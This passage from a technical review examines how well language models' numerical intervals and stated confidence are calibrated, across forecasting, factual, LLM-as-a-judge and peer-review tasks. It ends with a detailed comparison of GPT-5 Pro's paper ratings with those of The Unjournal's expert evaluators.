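Suppose a judge gives a paper a 4 with probability 0.55, a 3 with 0.25, a 5 with 0.12 and a 2 with 0.08. For a 90% interval, the program takes the scores 4, 3 and 5, whose probabilities total 0.92, and reports 3 to 5. If the judge instead put 0.50 on a 2 and 0.45 on a 5, the program would report 2 to 5, even though 3 and 4 together would have a probability of at most 0.05.

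Fewer companies now provide the probabilities that this method needs. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for five, and only in some configurations. It also reports that Google withdrew the probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Five tokens may be enough for a scale from 1 to 5, but they can miss most of the distribution on a scale from 0 to 100.

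The output format can also make the probabilities useless. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that the probabilities exceed 0.999 when a judge writes its verdict as structured JSON. An interval built from them would contain a single score at almost any confidence level.

### Repeating the question

A program can get an interval from a model by asking it the same question many times and using the spread of the answers. The ends of a 90% interval are the values that 5% and 95% of the answers fall below. These values are hard to estimate from only a few answers. If there are no ties, the range from the lowest to the highest of n answers contains the next answer with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). This probability is 67% for five answers and 90% for 19.

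For a model that reasons before it answers, repeated answers also capture the variation between lines of reasoning, which the token probabilities leave out.

Neither method measures how far the model's score is from the truth. A model that gives a paper 80 in every run has an interval of zero width, even if every human reviewer gives it 60.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and other models forecast the probability that Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. Across repeated runs, the forecasts for a trial typically had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A 90% interval based on this variation would extend only about 3 points on either side of the forecast. But 75.4% of the trials were completed, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, which was 4 to 10 points too low. One model, DeepSeek, gave the same forecast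 in all six runs for 43% of the trials and jumped between 0% and 100% on another 21%.

### Reading internal states

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a probe, a small neural network that reads another model's activations, to predict the distribution of that model's answers without asking it the same question repeatedly.

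Llama 2 7B, an open model, predicted the next value in tens of thousands of number series, 100 times for each series. The probe received the activations of the model's last eight layers at the end of the input, before the model had written anything. It learned to predict seven quantiles of the 100 answers, including the 5% and 95% quantiles that bound a 90% interval.

The training penalises errors unequally. For the 95% quantile, the penalty per unit of distance is 0.95 when the answer is above the probe's estimate and 0.05 when it is below. The total penalty is lowest when 5% of the answers lie above the estimate, which is the definition of that quantile.

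On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's answers. On real series, such as passenger numbers, they contained 88.5% when the training data included series from the same collections and 82.1% when it did not. The intervals from a probe trained only on artificial series contained 67.7%.

These figures measure how often the intervals contain the model's own answers, not the true next values. A perfect probe would therefore reproduce an overconfident model's narrow intervals. Using a probe is faster than sampling, since it predicted the next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers. However, it requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models, and each new model needs its own probe.

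### Coverage on forecasting questions

Qin and Andriushchenko generated their questions from news articles. Each question has a numerical answer that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from earlier in 2025 before answering. The table shows eight of the 11 models.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
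|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but all clearly fall short of 90%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and the newest here date from early 2026, so later models may come closer to 90%.

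The true values ranged from fractions to numbers in the millions. To compare widths, Qin and Andriushchenko applied the interval score to logarithms, so that an interval from 50 to 200 counts as equal in width to one from 5 million to 20 million. GPT-5.1's intervals scored clearly better than GPT-5.4's, although their coverage was almost identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide intervals that still missed about a third of the true values. Every model tended to give wider intervals when its estimate was further off.

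Three models also gave 80% and 95% intervals. They widened their intervals when asked for more certainty, but not by enough, so coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose.

More reasoning helped some models. The next table shows coverage by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before answering. The models received background information on each question but couldn't search for more.

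| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | Not available |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 improved by much more than the margin of error.

### Coverage on questions of fact

Hobor and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four datasets: personality traits, American health surveys, health statistics by country, and jobs and salaries. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so a model couldn't answer by recalling a published figure.

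Larger models' 95% intervals contained the true value more often, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider but did not significantly change their coverage. Reasoning may help more on the forecasting questions because a model can work from the background information, whereas it can't deduce how conscientious Germans are if it lacks the relevant facts.

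Coverage in this study is based only on the questions that each model answered. GPT-5-mini gave no valid answer to between 21% and 34% of the questions, depending on the effort setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model left 89% unanswered at low effort because it reached its output limit before answering. Comparisons between effort settings can therefore involve different questions.

Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval, a test of rough estimates such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is given as an exponent of ten, in this case 13. Small, now old models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave intervals for 500 such questions. Their 99% intervals contained the right exponent about 65% of the time.

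For one of these models, GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues compared the bounds it stated in words with intervals derived from its token probabilities. The scores are interval scores, so lower is better.

| Stated level | Coverage, bounds in words | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, bounds in words | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
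| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Intervals from token probabilities had much better coverage at every level. At 90%, though, their interval score was worse, because the extra width hurt the score more than the avoided misses helped it.

In *Predictive Credit* (2026), which tests forecasts of machine learning experiments, 80% intervals contained only 45.8% to 53.5% of the results. Wider intervals don't always improve coverage by much. In another set of forecasts, the average width of intervals for a system's accuracy rose from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points between two conditions, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. A few very wide intervals can raise the average width without preventing many misses.

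### How much too narrow are the intervals?

Coverage figures for 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% intervals aren't directly comparable. One way to compare them is to calculate how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach their stated coverage. If a model's errors follow a bell curve around its estimates, a 90% interval that actually has 79.1% coverage extends 1.26 standard deviations on each side instead of the 1.645 needed, so it should be 1.645 / 1.26 = 1.3 times as wide.

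| Test | Stated level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, best model | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, worst model | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 45.8–53.5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Epstein and colleagues, average | 99% | 65% | 2.8 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, best result | 95% | 44% | 3.4 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, worst result | 95% | 9% | 17 times |

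These factors are rough. Large errors are probably more common than a bell curve implies, and if so, the true factors are larger. With enough known answers, researchers can instead estimate the correction from past errors. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this for LLM judges, using human scores as the known answers.

A model's estimates may still be useful when its intervals are too narrow. *OpenEstimate* (2025) had six models give probability distributions for real-world quantities, and found these distributions about as useful as five samples from the data.

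### Why results differ between tasks

Some of the variation comes from difficulty, because confidence usually changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right with an average stated confidence of 80%, and 40% of hard questions right with an average stated confidence of 60%. It is underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect.

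Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, varied the difficulty of questions on one subject. Eleven models estimated the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, then stated the probability that the actual age at death would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the estimate. Official life tables supplied the correct probabilities. This resembles the last part of the four-step question for experts, because the model states its confidence in an interval of fixed width.

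For the narrowest interval, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the correct probability was 9.6%. On easier versions, they tended to be underconfident. Averaged over all versions, five reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence against an actual 54.2%, while six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% against an actual 52.8%. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about narrow intervals.

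An interval can also miss because its centre is wrong. On the American health questions, the models in Hobor and colleagues' study gave a median estimate of 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. In *Predictive Credit*, 109 of 111 forecasts with a stated direction predicted that a change would improve the result, but only 64 of the changes did. Slightly wider intervals don't help much with errors like these. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, counts intervals with a misplaced centre separately from those that are only too narrow.

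Coverage also varied with the size of the true value. In the forecasting test, most models' 90% intervals had over 80% coverage when the true value was between 1 and 10. When it was above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several.

Ratings are small numbers on a fixed scale, so even a rater who knows nothing about a paper can give a reasonable interval. The average of three reviews at NeurIPS 2014 had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across papers (the square root of 1.28 + 1.51/3). An interval of 2.2 points on either side of the conference average would contain about 90% of these averages. A model's intervals for individual papers are informative only if they are narrower than this and still contain about 90% of the averages. Coverage on questions about penny counts or silver deficits doesn't show whether a model's intervals for papers would meet that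 standard.

### The perception-tunnel theory

Asking for more certainty had almost no effect in FermiEval, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show. Epstein and colleagues explain this with what they call a perception tunnel. They assume a model has inferred a full probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies randomly between responses. The model then gives the correct interval for the slice, as if it were the whole distribution.

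If the full distribution is calibrated, an interval with a stated level of 1 − α has a coverage of

β × (1 − α)

Even a request for near certainty can't push coverage above β. With β set to 0.65, the formula gives these predictions:

| Stated level | Predicted coverage | Coverage of GPT-4o-mini's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

With 500 questions, the measured figures have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the theory fits them well.

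The theory also predicts that repeating the question would fix the problem. For a 90% interval, a program would collect many lower bounds and take the value that 5% of them fall below, then take the value that 95% of the upper bounds fall below. With β at 0.65, the slice starts at a random point between 0% and 35% of the full distribution. Each lower bound leaves out the first 5% of the slice, which is 3.25% of the full distribution, so it lies between 3.25% and 38.25%. The value that 5% of these bounds fall below lies at

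3.25% + 0.05 × 35% = 5%

This is the correct lower bound for a 90% interval. The two terms add up to 5% for any value of β, so there is no need to know how wide the slice is.

Other explanations fit the flat coverage equally well. The requested level may have little effect on the bounds a model writes, as Teigen and Jørgensen found for people. The repetition test could distinguish between these explanations. If the theory is right, the bounds should move a lot between responses, because the slice can start anywhere in the first 35% of the distribution. If they hardly move, combining them can't widen the interval much. The cancer trial forecasts moved by only about 2 points, which doesn't favour the theory, although they were single probabilities and came from different models.

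The theory also assumes the full distribution is calibrated, so it doesn't cover estimates that are consistently too low, like those for the health questions. And it doesn't explain why β is above 0.8 for one model's news forecasts and about 0.1 for another model's estimates of population statistics.

### How well do judges know when they are wrong?

Researchers more often ask LLM judges for a confidence level than for an interval. They can check these confidence levels when the correct verdicts are known. They group verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated judge.

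Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. They measured confidence by asking the model to state it, by asking for the verdict ten times and counting how many agreed with the majority, and by reading the token probabilities. The table gives accuracy when the model stated its confidence, then each method's calibration error in percentage points.

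| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten repeated verdicts | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

If GPT-4o's majority verdicts were also right about half the time, an error of 47 points means its ten verdicts almost always agreed. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-235B, had an accuracy of 77.4% and a calibration error of 11.8 for stated confidence, so the judge that was good at the task was much less overconfident.

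Some accuracies are far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The scoring probably counts other failures, such as invalid answers, as errors too. If so, the figures exaggerate the judges' overconfidence in choosing between the options.

Token probabilities can even be lower for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones. Qi and colleagues compared the two in three Qwen3.5 models. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the correct one had the higher probability only 32% to 49% of the time.

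Newer models are more accurate but not clearly better calibrated. Hsiao had ten models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and state their confidence in each verdict. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points for five of the models. For the last column, Hsiao warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing.

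| Judge | Standard prompt | With warning and debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 |

The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On its own, it reduced the error by an average of 4.5 points for older models and 3.6 for newer ones, while the debate alone changed the error by at most 0.2. The warning contains no information about the text under review, so it may work like the intelligence analysts' training course, by lowering confidence in general.

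Hsiao also found that the correlation between stated confidence and experts' ratings of news summaries rose steadily across four GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while the correlation for scores based on token probabilities went up and down. The advantage that Wang, Zhang and Choi found for token probabilities in models from 2024 may therefore not apply to current ones.

A judge that states its confidence after giving a rating is assessing its own answer, which may inflate its stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how likely each of four options was to be correct. Only one could be correct, so the probabilities should have totaled 100%. They totaled between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented the answer as a user's, and between 198% and 315% when it presented the answer as the model's own.

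### People and models on the same questions

None of the interval tests above gave people the same questions as the models, so they can't show whether people or models are more overconfident. Two tests of stated confidence gave the same questions to both.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models and one human volunteer 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of books and facts that nobody could know without having been there. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better.

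| Rater | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 |

The volunteer had the lowest calibration error but was less accurate than most of the better models. However, one person with internet access and a minute for each question can't represent people in general. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guessed and reported that they were guessing.

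*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested a larger group of people on questions from the same pool of 2,000 used for the models. The people were overconfident too, since only 81% of the answers they called certain were correct. But they were far less overconfident than any model of similar accuracy, and nearly 35% of the time they put their chance of being right at 50%. As people became less sure, their overconfidence shrank, while the models' grew. The models tested are at least a year and a half old, and results from the best models in *ConfidenceBench* suggest that the gap in overconfidence has narrowed.

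### Confidence ratings in peer review

Conferences ask reviewers to rate their own confidence, usually from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues also collected these ratings from their 12 models and compared them with those of the papers' human reviewers. Most models rated their confidence 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the human reviewers did, and two Qwen models rated theirs more than a point higher on some samples. A model could give lower scores than the human reviewers and still report higher confidence.

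The difference doesn't prove that the models are overconfident. The scale has no probabilities attached, and reviewers typically use it to report how well they know the field and how carefully they checked the paper. A person reviewing outside their speciality has good reason to choose a 2 or a 3, while a model has been trained on a wide range of text from every field. A fairer test would check whether a model's scores are closer to the human average when it reports a confidence of 5 than when it reports a 3.

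## What happened when experts and models rated the same papers with intervals?

In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro and five other models the form that The Unjournal's paid evaluators use to rate research papers. The form asks for a score and a 90% credible interval on every criterion. GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but its scores matched theirs less closely than the experts' scores matched one another. Experts' and models' intervals often did not contain the other raters' scores.

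### One form for experts and models

The Unjournal selects working papers in economics and social science that it considers potentially influential, and usually pays two experts to evaluate each one. The experts score a paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria:

- overall quality
- claims and evidence: how well the paper states and supports its claims
- methods: whether they are justified and robust
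- advancing knowledge and practice
- logic and communication
- open science: whether others could reproduce the work, including access to data and code
- relevance to global priorities

The scores are percentiles. A 70 means the paper is better than 70% of the serious research the expert has come across in the same area in the last three years. The expert should consider the true percentile equally likely to be above or below the score.

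The models received each paper as a PDF, with one long prompt that closely followed the experts' guidelines. It told them to ignore the authors' names and institutions and the place of publication. They had to write about 1,000 words on the paper's main problems before giving any scores, then check that the scores matched that text. The prompt also encouraged wide intervals when they were uncertain. Each model rated each paper once, without searching the web. A rating from GPT-5 Pro cost about a dollar.

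GPT-5 Pro rated 60 papers. Experts also rated 45 of them, with an average of 1.9 experts per paper. Two cheaper models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, rated the same 45, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 33 of them. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each rated at most 11 papers that had expert ratings, too few for a useful comparison.

### Average scores

The experts' overall scores averaged 74.2 and GPT-5 Pro's averaged 80.6. Neither average shows leniency by itself, because papers selected for their potential influence should be above the 50th percentile, though nobody knows how far above.

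The table compares GPT-5 Pro with the experts on all seven criteria. The last column isn't corrected for the comparison with an average.

| Criterion | Mean bias | Rank correlation between two experts | Rank correlation of GPT-5 Pro with expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +6.4 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | +4.0 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | +4.5 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Advancing knowledge | +7.9 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
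| Logic and communication | +9.6 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Open science | −17.0 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Global relevance | +6.1 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

GPT-5 Pro gave higher scores than the experts on every criterion except open science, where its scores were 17 points lower. This may be because the model was given only the PDF, while experts could look for the data and code online, but Klotzbücher and colleagues did not test this. The experts disagreed about which papers did well on open science, but random disagreement wouldn't move their average by 17 points.

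*LLM vs. Human Ratings* (2025) reports an earlier test on 28 papers, which found smaller differences between GPT-5 and the experts. GPT-5's overall scores were 1.6 points above the experts' average. Its scores were again lower than the experts' on open science, by 6.0 points, and exceeded theirs most on logic and communication, by 10.0 points.

The direction of the bias in overall scores depends on the model. On the 33 papers that Claude Opus 4.6 rated, its scores averaged 7.6 points below the experts' and GPT-5 Pro's averaged 5.1 points above. Given the same prompt and papers, the two models differed by 12.7 points on average.

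### Agreement on rankings and scores

GPT-5 Pro's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.517 with the experts' average. Comparing with an average raises the correlation, and correcting for this lowers it to 0.444. The correlation between two experts was 0.432, so by this measure GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would.

The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, gives a different result. It was 0.342 for GPT-5 Pro and 0.565 between experts. Klotzbücher and colleagues didn't correct the model's figure for the comparison with an average. The same correction would lower it to about 0.30 and widen the gap.

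Krippendorff's alpha, which also penalises differences in average and spread, supports the same conclusion. The next table shows all three measures for the 33 papers that four of the models rated. The rank correlations are corrected, but the models' Pearson correlations and alphas are not, so those two columns slightly favour the models.

| Rater | Mean bias | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Alpha |
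|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | +5.1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −7.6 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.3 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

GPT-5 Pro had the highest rank correlation of the four models and the lowest alpha. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest alpha, despite the largest bias.

GPT-5 Pro's higher average ratings explain only part of its low alpha. On all 45 papers, its alpha was 0.25, compared with 0.55 for the experts. A rough calculation from the published errors suggests that removing its average bias would raise its alpha to about 0.34.

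A few large errors probably explain much of the rest. On the 45 papers, GPT-5 Pro's mean absolute error was 10.3 points and its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 15.4. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same root mean squared error and a bias of 6.4, the mean absolute error would be about 12.3. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that most errors were modest and a few were very large. In the earlier test, GPT-5 gave 68 to a paper the experts scored 32.5 on average, and 48 to one they scored 80.

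Large errors affect rank correlation less. If the experts score a paper 30 and a model scores it 65, the paper can still be last in both rankings. The error then does not lower the rank correlation, but it lowers alpha and usually the Pearson correlation.

The experts show the opposite pattern, with a higher Pearson correlation than rank correlation. This would happen if they agreed much more about a few unusually weak papers than about the others. Reinstein found some support for this in The Unjournal's data. Alpha for the overall score was −0.01 in global health and −0.28 in development economics, the two fields with the most papers. It was 0.88 in a group of five miscellaneous economics papers, where scores varied most. These samples are small, but they suggest the experts' good overall agreement depends heavily on a few papers.

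### Is GPT-5 Pro as good as another expert?

Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Pro's ratings are comparable to those of an additional expert, but the evidence supports this only for rankings, not for scores. An editor could reasonably use GPT-5 Pro's ranking, like another expert's, to decide which papers to read first. But replacing one of two experts' scores with GPT-5 Pro's would usually raise the average by a few points and would sometimes make it badly wrong.

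Even the result for rankings is uncertain with so few papers. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro's uncorrected rank correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.70, and the one for two experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66. The experts' correlation was 0.43 with one pair from each of 37 papers and 0.38 with all 45 available pairs. The difference in Pearson correlation isn't firmly established either, because the confidence intervals overlap, so GPT-5 Pro could be a somewhat better or a much worse judge than an expert.

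Results for separate criteria are even less reliable. On global relevance, the correlation between two experts was only 0.13, but the small sample probably understates how well they agree. If 0.13 were the true figure, even a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.47 with the average of two experts, and GPT-5 Pro, at 0.43, would be almost perfect. Measured by alpha, GPT-5 Pro does not lead the experts on this criterion (0.25 against 0.33).

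The choice of papers can reverse the comparison between GPT-5 Pro and the experts. On claims and evidence, GPT-5 Pro had a lower alpha than the experts for the 45 papers (0.20 versus 0.42), but a higher one for the 33 that Claude Opus 4.6 rated (0.33 versus 0.07).

### Compressed, but still too spread out

Klotzbücher and colleagues describe compression as the most consistent pattern in the models' scores. Where experts gave a very high or very low score, GPT-5 Pro usually gave one closer to the middle. The researchers suggest alignment training as the cause, but they didn't test that explanation.

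GPT-5's overall scores in the earlier test were nevertheless too spread out. A calibrated judge's spread ratio would equal its Pearson correlation with the experts' average, but GPT-5's spread ratio was about 0.78 and its correlation was only 0.28. When GPT-5 scored two papers 10 points apart, the experts' scores differed by only 3.6 points on average.

GPT-5 Pro's correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.34, so its scores would be too compressed only if their standard deviation were less than about a third of the experts'. Klotzbücher and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of GPT-5 Pro's scores.

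### How wide were the intervals?

The experts' 90% intervals often spanned 20 to 40 points, and the models' were narrower. The April 2026 version of the study gives no average width for either group. An early project note put the model's intervals at about 10 points, but GPT-5 Pro's were probably wider. If its errors followed a bell curve, 10-point intervals centered on its scores would contain the experts' average only about 25% of the time, whereas its actual intervals for overall quality contained it 64% of the time.

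That figure comes from an earlier release of the results, which reported how often the models' intervals contained the experts' average score. The April version doesn't report coverage. The table compares the earlier figures for GPT-5 Pro with Reinstein's figures for how often one expert's interval contained another expert's score for the same paper.

| Criterion | Expert average inside GPT-5 Pro's interval | Another expert's score inside an expert's interval |
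|---|---|---|
| Overall | 64% | 65% |
| Claims and evidence | 39% | 42% |
| Methods | 59% | 56% |
| Advancing knowledge | 55% | 51% |
| Logic and communication | 36% | 53% |
| Open science | 33% | 39% |
| Global relevance | 49% | 54% |

The two columns look similar, but GPT-5 Pro had the easier test because an average varies less than one expert's score. Its intervals still did worse than the experts' on five of the seven criteria, though most of the differences were small.

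These figures need not be 90%, because the intervals are estimates of a paper's true percentile, not of other experts' scores. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 8 and 12 points, a calibrated interval for the panel mean would contain the average of two raters about 74% of the time. GPT-5 Pro's 64% for overall quality has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it could be consistent with good calibration.

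This explanation doesn't fully account for the low figures for logic and communication and for open science. GPT-5 Pro's intervals were probably in the wrong place on these criteria, since its scores were 9.6 points above the experts' on one and 17 points below on the other.

The other models' intervals weren't clearly better. For overall quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash's intervals contained the expert average 66% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini's did 49% of the time. No coverage figures are available for Claude Opus 4.6.

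The experts' figures have also led to different conclusions. Hugh-Jones (2024), in *A first look at Unjournal's data*, found that 57% of overall scores fell inside the other expert's interval and suggested that the experts might be overconfident. Reinstein was more cautious about the later figures, and describes the guidelines as asking experts to allow for variation among informed experts. Experts who did this would give wider intervals than those who considered only their own uncertainty, even if both were equally sure of their own views.

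The intervals also failed to cover the largest disagreements. *LLM vs. Human Ratings* lists the 15 cases in which GPT-5 and the experts were furthest apart, by 30 to 62 points. In every case, GPT-5's score was outside the experts' interval and the experts' average was outside GPT-5's. On one paper's global relevance, for instance, GPT-5 gave 78 and the experts gave 16.

### How to compare the intervals fairly

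A fair comparison would test the experts' and the model's intervals against the same scores. The study's code and data are public, and 37 of the 45 papers have at least two experts, so researchers could do this without collecting new ratings:

1. For a paper with experts A and B, check whether B's score is inside A's interval and whether it is inside the model's.
2. Swap the experts, so that both intervals are tested against A's score.
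3. Calculate coverage and the average interval score for the experts and for the model.
4. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole papers, because two comparisons on the same paper aren't independent.

Suppose expert A gives a paper 70, with an interval of 55 to 85, and expert B gives it 82, with an interval of 74 to 92. The model's interval is 76 to 86. The interval score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 for each point by which it misses.

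| Score to be covered | Expert's interval | Model's interval |
|---|---|---|
| B's score, 82 | A's contains it: 30 | Contains it: 10 |
| A's score, 70 | B's misses by 4: 18 + 80 = 98 | Misses by 6: 10 + 120 = 130 |
| Average interval score | 64 | 70 |

The experts' and the model's intervals each contained the target 50% of the time, but the experts had the better average score. The model's narrower intervals gave it a lower score when they contained the target and a larger penalty when they missed it.

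Among 851 intervals from The Unjournal's experts, Reinstein found six with zero width and ten that didn't contain the expert's own best estimate, so the data would need some cleaning first.

This test would show whose intervals fit other experts' opinions better, but not whose were calibrated for the true percentile. A model could score better by giving intervals wide enough to allow for disagreement, even if its ratings reflected the paper's quality less accurately.

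### Limits of the evidence

The papers aren't typical of research in general, because The Unjournal chose them for their importance and most come from economics and related policy fields. Leaving out weaker papers tends to lower correlations, because the remaining papers are more alike. Both experts and models might agree better on a random sample of submissions.

The expert average is noisy because each paper had only about two experts. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.43, their average has a reliability of only about 0.60. More experts per paper would give a better reference and make it easier to tell an unusual opinion from a poor judgement.

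Some of the experts used a slightly different scale from the models. The Unjournal added the comparison with recent research to its description of the scores around the end of 2023, so earlier evaluators worked from a different description. The models used the later version for every paper, which could explain some of the difference in average scores.

Each model rated each paper only once, so the study can't separate a model's typical score from random variation between runs. If GPT-5 Pro's score for a paper varies by several points from run to run, averaging a few runs might improve its agreement with the experts. Repeated runs would also show whether its intervals are at least wide enough to contain its later scores.

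The training data for some of the models may have included the papers or the experts' evaluations. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations and scores, and Hugh-Jones had analysed 39 evaluations of 21 papers by July 2024, before GPT-5 Pro's training cutoff at the end of that September. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any known ratings, but nobody can verify that the model followed it. Comparing the model's agreement with the experts on papers evaluated before and after the cutoff would help show whether exposure affected its ratings, although the two groups would be small and might differ in other ways.

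### What journal tiers could settle

Evaluators also use the form to give a best estimate and a 90% interval for the journal tier where the paper should appear and for the tier where it will appear. The prediction of where it will appear can eventually be checked without relying on other evaluators' opinions.

Once enough outcomes are known, researchers could calculate the coverage and interval scores of experts and models for the same event. They could also check whether the papers that GPT-5 Pro predicted would do better than the experts expected did reach better journals. If so, the model's predictions would have captured something the experts missed, but if the experts' predictions were closer, the model's disagreement would look more like error. Klotzbücher and colleagues propose this comparison but haven't yet carried it out.

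The experts disagree about where papers will appear. Only 61% of their estimates fell inside the other expert's interval. Two different estimates can't both be exactly right, but both intervals can contain the outcome if they are wide enough.

A useful test would require experts and models to beat the interval score of a simple baseline that gives every paper the same interval. The experts' predictions average 3.88 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so they expect most papers to reach fairly good journals. If the outcomes are similar, an interval of about 2.6 to 5 for every paper might achieve 90% coverage without anyone reading the papers.

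The scale also makes intervals hard to interpret. The guidelines tell evaluators to answer 2.2 if a paper has an 80% chance of reaching a tier-2 journal and a 20% chance of reaching tier 3. The paper can appear in only one of those tiers, so an evaluator who is very sure of the chances might give a narrow interval around 2.2 that includes neither 2 nor 3. A 90% interval for the outcome would have to run from 2 to 3.

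Researchers would also have to decide how to treat papers that are still unpublished. Waiting for all of them could take years, while leaving them out would remove many of the papers that journals rejected. With 45 outcomes, a rater whose intervals have a true coverage of 90% could easily have a measured coverage anywhere from 81% to 99%. That many outcomes is enough to detect intervals that miss half the time, but not to rank raters with similar coverage.

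Publication also depends on editors' tastes and authors' connections, so a model could predict journals well by learning these patterns and still be poor at judging research. Its training data may even include the outcomes, since some of the papers date from 2017. The prompt includes an instruction to predict as if the outcome were unknown, but neither people nor models can do this reliably. The cleanest test would use papers that The Unjournal evaluates before journal publication and after the model's training data ends.

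## Can human ratings correct a model's scores and intervals?

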